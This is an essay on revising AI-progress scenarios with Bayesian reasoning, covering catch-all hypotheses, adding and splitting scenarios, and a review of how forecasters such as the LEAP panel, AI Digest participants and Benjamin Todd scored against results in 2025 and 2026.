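Filtering a model's simulations can select only futures the model can produce, and weighting scenarios has the same limitation. Bayes' rule compares the scenarios in a set only with one another, so even if all of them are wrong, their weights still add up to 100%, and the scenario that fits the news least badly gains the most.

Suppose the planner with weights of 30%, 50% and 20% learns in late 2026 that AI has solved several famous open problems in mathematics, while the economy has hardly changed. This news had a 0.1% chance under the slow scenario, in which AI is far worse at mathematics, and a 1% chance under the continued scenario. The mathematics is less surprising under the fast scenario, but AI that capable should already be changing the economy, so the combination had only a 3% chance. These numbers are invented, as is the 20% for the catch-all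 in the last row.

| Scenario | Chance of the news | Weight before and after, no catch-all | Weight before and after, with a catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.1% | 30% → 2.7% | 28.5% → 1.4% |
| Continued | 1% | 50% → 44.2% | 47.5% → 22.9% |
| Fast | 3% | 20% → 53.1% | 19% → 27.5% |
| Catch-all | 20% | | 5% → 48.2% |

Without a catch-all, the new weights look almost the same as those after the early test result in the earlier example, when fast progress rose to 51%. But that result had an overall chance of 23.5%, while this news had a chance of only 1.1%. The weights don't show this difference, so it is worth recording the overall chance as well.

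A low total probability is a warning about a set of scenarios only when some other explanation would have made the news much more likely. Any exact sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a chance of about one in a million, so a low probability alone doesn't show that the coin is unfair.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive. The results favour a careless kitchen over a careful one by more than three million to one, yet even a careless kitchen had only a 0.03% chance of producing them. The inspector then wonders whether the test strips were contaminated, which would make five positives certain. Even if contamination had seemed only 1% likely at the start, it would now be about 98%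 likely.

### The catch-all

To address this problem, the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the named ones is true. In the table, the planner gives the catch-all 5% and multiplies the other weights by 0.95. After the news, the catch-all rises to 48%.

With the earlier conditional forecasts of 2%, 15% and 70%, the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 is 44% if the set has no catch-all. With a catch-all, the chance could be anywhere from 23% to 71%, because the planner has no forecast for a future that nobody has described.

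The 20% is the weak point because the catch-all has no story from which to estimate how likely the news was. For the fast scenario, the planner can estimate this roughly by reading the story. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, explains that the catch-all includes every hypothesis that nobody takes seriously and every one that nobody has thought of. Some of these would make the evidence certain, but the planner can't infer the average over all of them from that. Estimating the average would require guessing how science will develop.

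The catch-all's updated weight depends heavily on how likely the news was under it. If that probability was 2%, the weight would rise only to about 9%, and if it was 50%, the weight would rise to 70%. A planner who chooses the probability after hearing the news can get almost any weight.

Salmon's solution is to compare only the named hypotheses. The odds of fast against continued progress are 1.2 in both versions of the table, whatever the planner assumes about the catch-all. Those odds are enough for a scientist choosing between two theories, but a planner dividing a budget also has to know how much total weight the named scenarios deserve, and the odds don't show that.

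Philosophers disagree about whether to give the catch-all a numerical probability. Shimony advised against it, and Wenmackers and Romeijn represent its probability by a symbol with no fixed value. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects the common view that catch-all hypotheses are defective. For planning, a range is a reasonable compromise. Here the planner could report that the catch-all now has a probability between 9% and 70%. That range is too wide to support a forecast but high enough to justify looking for the missing scenario.

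### Adding a scenario to the set

Suppose the planner adds a fourth scenario, called lopsided progress, in which AI becomes excellent at research problems whose answers a computer can check but improves much more slowly at other work. Ordinary Bayesian updating has no rule for adding a scenario, because it assumes every possibility was on the list from the start.

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, supplied one. When people discover a new possibility, they take its probability proportionally from the old ones, so the odds between any two old possibilities A and B stay the same:

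new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B).

If a planner with the original weights adds a scenario and gives it 10%, the others shrink in proportion, to 27%, 45% and 18%. One of Karni and Vierø's examples is Columbus, who could plan for shipwreck, for turning back or for reaching India, but not for finding a continent he didn't know existed. The discovery added an outcome but gave him no obvious reason to revise the relative chances of the others.

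A planner who already has a catch-all can take the new scenario's weight from it. Suppose lopsided progress accounted for three of the catch-all's original five percentage points, and the news had a 30% chance under lopsided progress and a 5% chance under the rest of the catch-all. The weighted average of these chances is the 20% used before. After the news, lopsided progress has a weight of 43% and the remaining catch-all has 5%. If the milestone has a 25% chance under lopsided progress, its overall chance is now between 34% and 38%, a much narrower range than 23% to 71%.

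The narrower range depends on the three points, which the planner chose after hearing the news. Because anyone can write a story that makes a known event certain, the planner should ask how much weight the new scenario would have deserved a year earlier and what it implies about the future. Lopsided progress, for example, implies that AI will keep improving faster at proofs and programming than at running a business.

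The catch-all also shrinks each time a new scenario takes some of its probability. The philosopher John Earman objected that later theories would therefore start with smaller and smaller probabilities. But a planner whose set has just missed something important has a reason to make the catch-all larger in the next set.

### Objections to keeping the old odds

Sometimes a new possibility changes how people should interpret what they already know. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who sees their partner, supposedly working late, enter their best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the pair may be planning a surprise birthday party, which had never occurred to the person. The suggestion makes an affair seem less likely than before, relative to an innocent friendship.

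The same can happen to a planner who raised the weight of fast progress after an AI did well on a mathematics test. If the planner then realises that companies could train AI intensively on problems with checkable answers, the test result is weaker evidence of fast progress in general, and the odds of fast progress relative to continued progress should fall.

A defender of the rule could say that the planner does this in two steps, first adding the possibility without changing the odds and then learning something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, since nothing new has happened to cause it. Either way, a planner who adds a scenario should recheck the old likelihood ratios before relying on the old odds.

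*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) uses two cases with the same formal structure to raise a different problem. In the first, you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it is equally likely to be either of them. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. It seems natural to lower the probabilities for Bob and the landlord while keeping them equal.

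In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads must stay at 50%, so any probability you give to Stonehenge has to come from the lion, which was as likely as heads before and is now less likely.

The planner has to decide whether lopsided progress is a separate future or a version of an existing scenario. If it is one way for continued progress to happen, its probability should come from the continued-progress scenario alone. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) recommends settling how the set of possibilities has changed before deciding how to extend beliefs to it.

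In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) asks why anyone should keep the old odds after learning that their basis was incomplete, and points out that the rule doesn't determine how much weight the new possibility gets. He still expects the rule to be useful in economics, but thinks it suits minor discoveries better than ones that transform a person's outlook. Some experimental evidence supports this distinction. Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann found that people did not systematically depart from the rule when the world after an unforeseen event still contained parts of the old one, and they contrasted this with situations where the whole regime might have changed.

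The old odds are a sensible starting point if adding a new scenario doesn't change the causes assumed in the others, but they are much less useful if the surprise shows that the planner misunderstood what drives AI progress.

### Mathematics without an economic boom

The planner's news is close to what happened in 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem was about 2054. The question gave the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, as examples. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

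AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, according to Todd, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's AI. The proof is in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

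An event with a 7% chance is not extraordinary, so one solved problem would have been only moderate evidence against Todd's view. Hundreds of solved problems are much stronger evidence. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas. Like most forecasters, he was right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

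AI's mathematical results arrived without an economic boom because the two depend on different things. A mathematical proof is finished once someone has checked it, and a computer can do much of the checking. For AI to raise GDP noticeably, thousands of companies have to buy it, trust it and reorganise their work. A scenario in which great scientific ability and an economic boom arrive together therefore combines at least two forecasts. Someone who treated them as one would have expected too much of the economy in 2026 by looking at the mathematics, or missed how capable AI had become by looking at GDP.

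### Splitting a bundle

To split a bundled scenario, the planner lists its main claims and asks which could be true without the others. Each claim that can vary separately and would change the plan becomes its own dimension. The planner then estimates the probability of each combination. This invented example uses two yes-or-no questions, with probabilities estimated before the news.

| | AI transforms the economy by 2030 | It doesn't | Total |
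|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes major mathematical breakthroughs by the end of 2026 | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| It doesn't | 5% | 65% | 70% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

After the breakthroughs, only the top row is still possible, and the chance of an economic transformation rises from 20% to 50%. If the set had only two scenarios, one with both the breakthroughs and the transformation and one with neither, the chance would have risen to 100%.

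The absence of economic effects so far is also evidence, but weaker than it may seem. Suppose there was a 60% chance of seeing only small effects by late 2026 if a transformation was coming by 2030, and a 98% chance if it wasn't. Seeing only small effects would then lower the probability of a transformation by 2030 from 50% to 38%, which is still nearly twice the original 20%.

The parts of a split scenario can still be related. Multiplying the two totals, 30% and 20%, would have put the chance of both things happening at 6% instead of 15%. The table preserves the connection, but it grows quickly as the planner adds questions. It makes sense to split only where a plan would differ, and to write full stories for a few of the combinations.

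Reviewers' comments led the Government Office for Science to make this kind of split, between labour displacement and adoption. The new Augmented Growth scenario scores 4 out of 5 for adoption but only 2 for labour displacement, a difference that a single combined score would hide.

### A survey with no "none of these"

LEAP's scenarios for 2030 bundled software, research, writing and robots. LEAP told experts that they might expect faster progress in some abilities than in others, but asked them to choose the scenario that fitted best overall. In 2030, a panellist who sees brilliant AI mathematics but clumsy household robots will have to choose on the same basis, and the vote won't show how poorly the chosen scenario fitted.

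Bouchard objected that even the slowest of the three scenarios was fast. In it, AI writes literature reviews at the level of a capable doctoral student, resolves most customer complaints and produces a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Bouchard considered this nearly AGI, or AGI outright, and noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032. Calling this scenario "slow" might also have led experts to expect more progress than they otherwise would. Bouchard wanted a lowest option in which AI more or less stagnated.

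One of the report's authors, not speaking officially for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that the question asked for the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower and "rapid" anything faster. The author said the question was never meant to measure the extremes, and that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer and the answers worse. Some respondents had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author did agree that the report should have said "best matching" when presenting the results, and promised to correct it.

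The reply is right about the logic, since every future has a closest match among three options. But an expert who expected AI progress to halt completely would give the same answer as one who expected a steady advance to the slow scenario, even though a government would prepare for those futures very differently. At the other end, "rapid" includes both AI that just meets the description and AI far beyond it. Nobody can tell from one version of the question whether the labels influenced the experts. To find out, the institute would have to give a second version, with a stagnation option, to a comparable group.

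If planners define a scenario's weight as the chance that it will be the closest match, their catch-all will have zero weight, because some scenario is always closest. They need a minimum standard, such as requiring a scenario to get at least three of its five main features right. A future in which no scenario meets that standard belongs in the catch-all.

### Deciding when to redraw

A set can also become outdated without any single surprise. The UK government developed its first scenarios in 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025, and it replaced them in June 2026. The Government Office for Science reports that by then, the length of software tasks that leading AIs could complete about half the time had grown from around four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. ChatGPT had grown from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025.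 China had become the leader in open-weight models, and American policy had shifted from safety towards growth.

To help the new set last longer, the office described outcomes in 2030, such as which mental tasks people would still do better than AI, instead of tracking individual models that would soon be out of date. But it also says the real future could combine parts of several scenarios or move from one to another, so even an up-to-date set may not include one that fits.

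Planners can decide in advance what would make them redraw their scenarios. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) describes a rule in which people update with Bayes' rule if the news had a probability above some threshold. Otherwise, they reconsider which set of starting probabilities to use. The planner's mathematics news had a 1.1% chance under the original set, so with a threshold of 2% or 5%, the planner would reconsider that set.

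The right threshold depends on how many signposts the planner follows. With ten independent yes-or-no signposts a year and a threshold of 5%, even a good set has up to a 40% chance of triggering a false alarm each year. At 2%, the chance is at most 18%. A lower threshold causes fewer unnecessary revisions, but the planner may keep a bad set for longer.

Replacing a set in this way breaks Bayes' rule, and someone who does it can in principle accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Weinstein's *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (2010) shows that these losses are small if the replacements are rare. Replacing the set may even help, since Bervoets, Faure and Renou's *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2024) proves that when the available models are wrong, some other ways of learning can do better than Bayes' rule. But a planner who changes the scenarios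 after every awkward result will never find out whether any of them were useful. The old set, with its dates and weights, should stay on file so that someone can still score it.

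## How well forecasters have revised their AI forecasts

Since 2022, several groups have collected large sets of AI forecasts, and enough deadlines have passed to score many of them. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. Their record on AI's effects in the wider world is more mixed, and some of the best-known predictions were too early.

### The 2022 tournament

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI. So far, 38 of the 172 questions have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that later occurred.

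| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The same advances in language models lay behind all four, so the results are not independent evidence for the experts' view of AI. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour that view by about 65 to one, which is far too strong.

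Superforecasters earned their name mainly on political questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters did events 60 days away. That skill did not help them predict how fast AI would improve, though they were about as accurate as the experts across all 38 questions in the tournament.

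Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. These forecasters did not underestimate new technology in general, so their mistake about AI needs a more specific explanation.

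Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The comparison favors the rules because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving trends. For AI benchmarks, assuming no change would have produced very bad forecasts. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical member's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

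Not all earlier forecasts were too slow. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared these estimates with actual progress and found that the researchers had got the overall pace about right. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, research publishing and, to a lesser extent, the AI economy.

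### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress for the AI Digest, a website about AI trends. They were an unusual group. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

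| Measure | Start of 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
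| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with errors in both directions. Some forecasters who underestimated Cybench scores thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Those who overestimated SWE-bench scores expected them to climb quickly towards the maximum, as scores often do once a test becomes manageable.

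The largest proportional error was in public concern about technology, which the median forecast put at more than three times its actual level. Epoch AI suspects that many participants chose a round number. It was more struck by the error in revenue, where the actual figure was almost twice the forecast. One cause was that the survey's starting figure for OpenAI was out of date, as it came from August 2024. The three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, when it actually grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

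Survey participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecast was 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Many participants doubted that AI could give real help to people without expert training. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's developments about as accurately as those who expected it later. A person can correctly predict AI's test scores for the next year and still be wrong about how relevant those tests are to replacing human workers, so one year of accurate forecasts is weak evidence for anyone's timeline.

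### Forecasts overtaken within months

The experts on the LEAP panel expected slower progress than the AI Digest's readers did. The table compares some of the panel's median forecasts with later results, most of them from Todd's review.

| Measure and date of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mid-2025) | Experts: 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 41% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
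| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems (late 2025) | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Time horizon at 80% success (spring 2026) | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was only slightly too low. The median expert asked by Murphy and colleagues gave a 25% chance to a score above 41.3%, and the actual score was just below that. The longer-term forecasts were much less accurate. The median expert gave a 25% chance to a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that level more than four years before that date.

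In their written reasons, some experts who gave low forecasts said they thought the fastest progress was already over, although the best score was still 19%. One mathematician doubted that language models could ever excel at complex mathematics, because it demands creativity that doesn't come from patterns in language. Experts with higher forecasts pointed out that AI is easier to train on such problems because a computer can check the answers.

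The test changed between the forecast and the result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If some of those errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, part of the rise to 94% came from fixing the test.

The programming result is also less reliable than it looks. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five (33%). But the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025, or eight problems out of 15. On either figure, AI reached within weeks a level that the experts had expected to take five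 years.

The panel's time-horizon forecast was nearly out of date before the survey closed. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and listed 1.5 hours as the current record. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, though Todd dates this result to April. The expert panel's median year for reaching an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If the horizon reaches Todd's figure of six hours by December 2026 and doubles every four months, it will pass eight hours less than two months later.

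### Predictions that were too fast

Few benchmark forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred, so it helps to look for examples among other kinds of forecast. The scenario AI 2027 was too fast, as events in 2025 moved at about 65% of its pace. The AI Futures Project raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

The leaders of AI companies also expected progress too soon. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), published by the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, counts this as a miss. It also counts as misses Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 and the prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Of the five predictions with a settled result,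 it counts only one as correct, the one about a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad.

The site picks what it calls the loudest predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about company leaders in general. Grading predictions as right or wrong also treats one that comes true nine months late the same as one that never comes true. Todd measures the delay instead. He concludes that anyone who expected what the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

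Some forecasters also expected people to adopt AI faster than they did. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded ten of its own predictions from 2025 and found two hits, five partial successes and three misses. One miss was that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents that shop for customers. But forecasters also expected too little revenue, and they expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, when the figure was 5.7%. Their errors therefore don't show a general pattern of underestimating AI's abilities and overestimating its use.

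### How one panel changed its mind

A survey's average can change just because different people took part. To see how individuals revised their views, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded to both the first wave of LEAP, in mid-2025, and the eighth, about nine months later.

Both times, the panellists forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 using the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by importance. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("century"), agriculture at 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at 10 ("epoch"). Each panellist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an average expected level. The Institute made the same comparison for members of the public.

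| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. That is a noticeable change for nine months, but some participants revised in opposite directions, even though they all follow the subject closely and had seen the same year of news. About 74% ended within one level of their first answer, 15% had risen by more than one level, and 11% had fallen by more than one.

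Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as far as experts did, roughly halving the gap between the two groups. In the first wave, superforecasters most often ranked "technology of the decade" highest, but by the eighth wave they most often ranked "technology of the century" highest. They had expected less of AI and were more surprised by it, so the larger revision was sensible.

Nobody can yet say whether the panel moved far enough, because the question is about 2040 and test scores are only indirect evidence of social impact. But the same survey suggests that the panel's short-term forecasts were still lagging. The panelists had just raised their estimate of AI's importance, yet they forecast a time horizon for December that AI had almost reached in May.

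### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Individual timelines have changed direction more than once. The best-known forecast of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, which centred on the 2050s for AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that Cotra's main assumption, that progress would come from ever more computing power, was right. But by 2022 Cotra had moved the date to 2040, and in 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson added the possibility of AI improving itself, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

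A model can be right about what causes AI progress and still be decades off on the date, because the date depends on how much progress is still needed and how fast it comes. As an invented example, suppose AGI needs a trillion times more effective compute than today's AI, which is 12 tenfold increases. AGI is 30 years away if each increase takes two and a half years, but 12 years away if each takes one year. Forecasters have to estimate this growth rate from a few years of data.

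In 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release, most prominent forecasters who had published more than one date for AGI moved their dates earlier. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, while Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, the forecasters who published revisions again moved their dates earlier. This history is approximate because people define AGI differently and some changed their definition between forecasts.

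Moving a forecast later and then earlier can be a sound response to mixed evidence rather than an overreaction. In 2025, METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, and the AI Futures Project corrected mistakes in its model that had made its dates too early. The AI Digest survey suggests that people who already expected AGI soon had predicted the year's benchmark results fairly closely, so the results gave them little reason to shorten their timelines. In early 2026, the time horizon stayed on its faster trend, and programmers began to hand much longer jobs to AI.

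Augenblick and Rabin's test for excess movement is inconclusive here too. If a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 40% to 55%, back to 40% and up to 55% again, the squared changes add up to about 0.07. A rational forecaster who starts at 40% would on average accumulate 0.24 by the time the answer is known, so three swings of this size are well within the normal range, though ten or 15 more would be suspicious.

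Changes in the median also make forecasts look less stable than they are. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved earlier by about two years between December 2025 and August 2026, but his 80% interval in August still included every median he had given since December. His median had moved within a range of dates he considered realistic throughout.

It is harder to interpret why so many forecasters revised in the same direction together. They were reacting to the same models and METR measurements, which is a good reason to do so. But they also read one another, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland openly gave some weight to AI researchers' predictions. If several forecasters shorten their timelines partly because the others have, an outsider who counts each revision as separate evidence will shorten their own timeline too much.

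### Why people move too little and too much

People can underreact to evidence. Ward Edwards described the classic experiments in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). One bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this is the mostly red bag are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. Most people said 70% to 80%. Edwards estimated that people needed between two and five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should have.

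LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores look conservative in the same way, but AI forecasters have less information than the people in the experiments, who knew exactly what each bag contained and that every draw was independent. An AI forecaster doesn't know how likely a result was under each scenario, or how many separate pieces of evidence a dozen new scores provide. If all 12 scores come from one model, a forecaster may be right to wait for several results before making a large change.

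Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found in experiments and market data that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The researchers suggest that people can usually tell which way a piece of evidence points but not how strong it is, so they treat all of it as moderately strong. Suppose someone starts at 50% and treats any piece of evidence as if its likelihood ratio were 2. They will move to 67%, when they should move to 52% for weak evidence with a true ratio of 1.1 and to 95% for strong evidence with a ratio of 20.

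A forecaster with this habit would revise their forecast back and forth with each month's announcements and still respond too slowly when the pace of progress really changed. The habit could therefore explain both the reversals in individual timelines and the slowness of LEAP's forecasts, though too few forecasts have been published to prove it. The remedy would be to judge how strong each piece of evidence is before asking what it supports. A general rule to update more, or to update less, would correct one error and worsen the other.

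*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined how people revised their forecasts in a four-year tournament, using more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts, while weaker ones tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes.

AI forecasters could misuse this finding. The people who made small changes did better because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. The questions were also mostly about political events, where news tends to arrive gradually. If an expert expected a score of 33% in 2030 and saw it weeks later, the first forecast was far off, and small changes would only have prolonged the error. Frequent updating is easier to recommend, since it at least makes forecasters look at the evidence before it accumulates.

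### Todd's two mistakes

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. When he checked his numbers in October 2026, he found that he had mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

Three of his five formal forecasts for LEAP were inside the ranges he had given, and the other two were much too low. LEAP asks for ranges that should contain the result half the time, so if those were the ranges he checked, two misses in five are no sign of overconfidence. The size of the misses is more worrying. He had forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% for 2030, well above the panel's median, and AI had almost reached it by September 2026.

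Todd blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or the old one would return. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would accelerate further.

In an invented example, an AI has a time horizon of one hour, which might double every eight months, as it used to, or every four months, as it has recently. After two years, the horizon would be eight hours on the old trend and 64 on the new one. The halfway point, counted in doublings, is about 23 hours. That is a reasonable hedge as a single number, but a planner who prepares only for 23 hours will not be ready for eight hours or 64, which are both more likely.

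The better approach is to keep the trends as two scenarios, each with a 50% weight, and adjust the weights as evidence arrives. After six months, the horizon would be 1.7 hours under the old trend and 2.8 hours under the new one. If the measured horizon is close to 2.8 hours, and that result was four times as likely under the new trend as under the old, the new trend's weight rises to 80%. Someone who had recorded only the halfway forecast would find the result somewhat higher than expected and might make a small adjustment.

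Todd's other mistake was to misread steady progress on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the score by equal amounts. He had tended to treat a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, but on a logarithmic scale it is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months and keeps doubling at that rate, it reaches 32% after another 18 months. If it gains two points every six months instead, it reaches only 10% in that time.

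A score can't keep doubling as it approaches 100%, so near that limit a forecaster should extrapolate the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), instead of the score p. On that scale, going from 90% to 95% is about as large a step as going from 2% to 4%, because both roughly double the odds.

Using the right scale would still have left the FrontierMath forecasts far too low. The best score was 19% in mid-April 2025 and 41% at the end of the year. Extending that trend in a straight line gives 62% by mid-September 2026, and extending the growth in the odds gives 67%. The actual score was 94%. Most of that gap must come from faster progress or from the corrections to the test. The choice of scale matters much more when scores are still below 10%, which is when forecasters make their first long-range forecasts for a new test.

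Todd reports that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is encouraging, but he is judging his own forecasts, and only a few of them over less than a year. He thinks he may have been too optimistic in only one area, revenue, where he forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

### Correcting for past misses

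The easiest correction is to start from current data. The AI Digest gave its participants an old revenue figure. The FrontierMath record that LEAP cited, 19%, rose to 29% in August 2025, soon after the forecasts came in, and the time-horizon record it cited doubled while the survey was still open. If a quantity doubles every four months, starting from a four-month-old figure halves every later forecast. Organisers could send participants any new record and let them revise their answers before the survey closes.

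Forecasters can also start from the trend, on a suitable scale, and depart from it only for a reason they can state. The 2022 tournament supports this, since even superforecasters did not beat simple extrapolation. It also supports taking the median of many people's forecasts, but a median can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, as LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts show.

Any further correction should apply only to the type of forecast that missed. Someone whose forecast for a mathematics benchmark was three years too late has no good reason to bring every AI date forward by three years. Forecasts of public concern and automated shopping were too fast, and AI 2027 was too fast overall. Accuracy on short-term questions also doesn't show who is right about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants'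 accuracy so far and their estimates of the risk of human extinction.

Forecasters can easily overcorrect after several misses in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that they have a lasting tendency to underestimate the speed of AI progress. If they have it, 80% of their misses would be underestimates, compared with half if they don't. After four underestimates in a row, the chance of a lasting tendency rises to 74% if the misses are independent. If all four came from one unexpected advance and so count as a single miss, it rises only to 41%. The benchmark misses since 2022 are somewhere between these cases, because a few improvements in training language models caused many of them.

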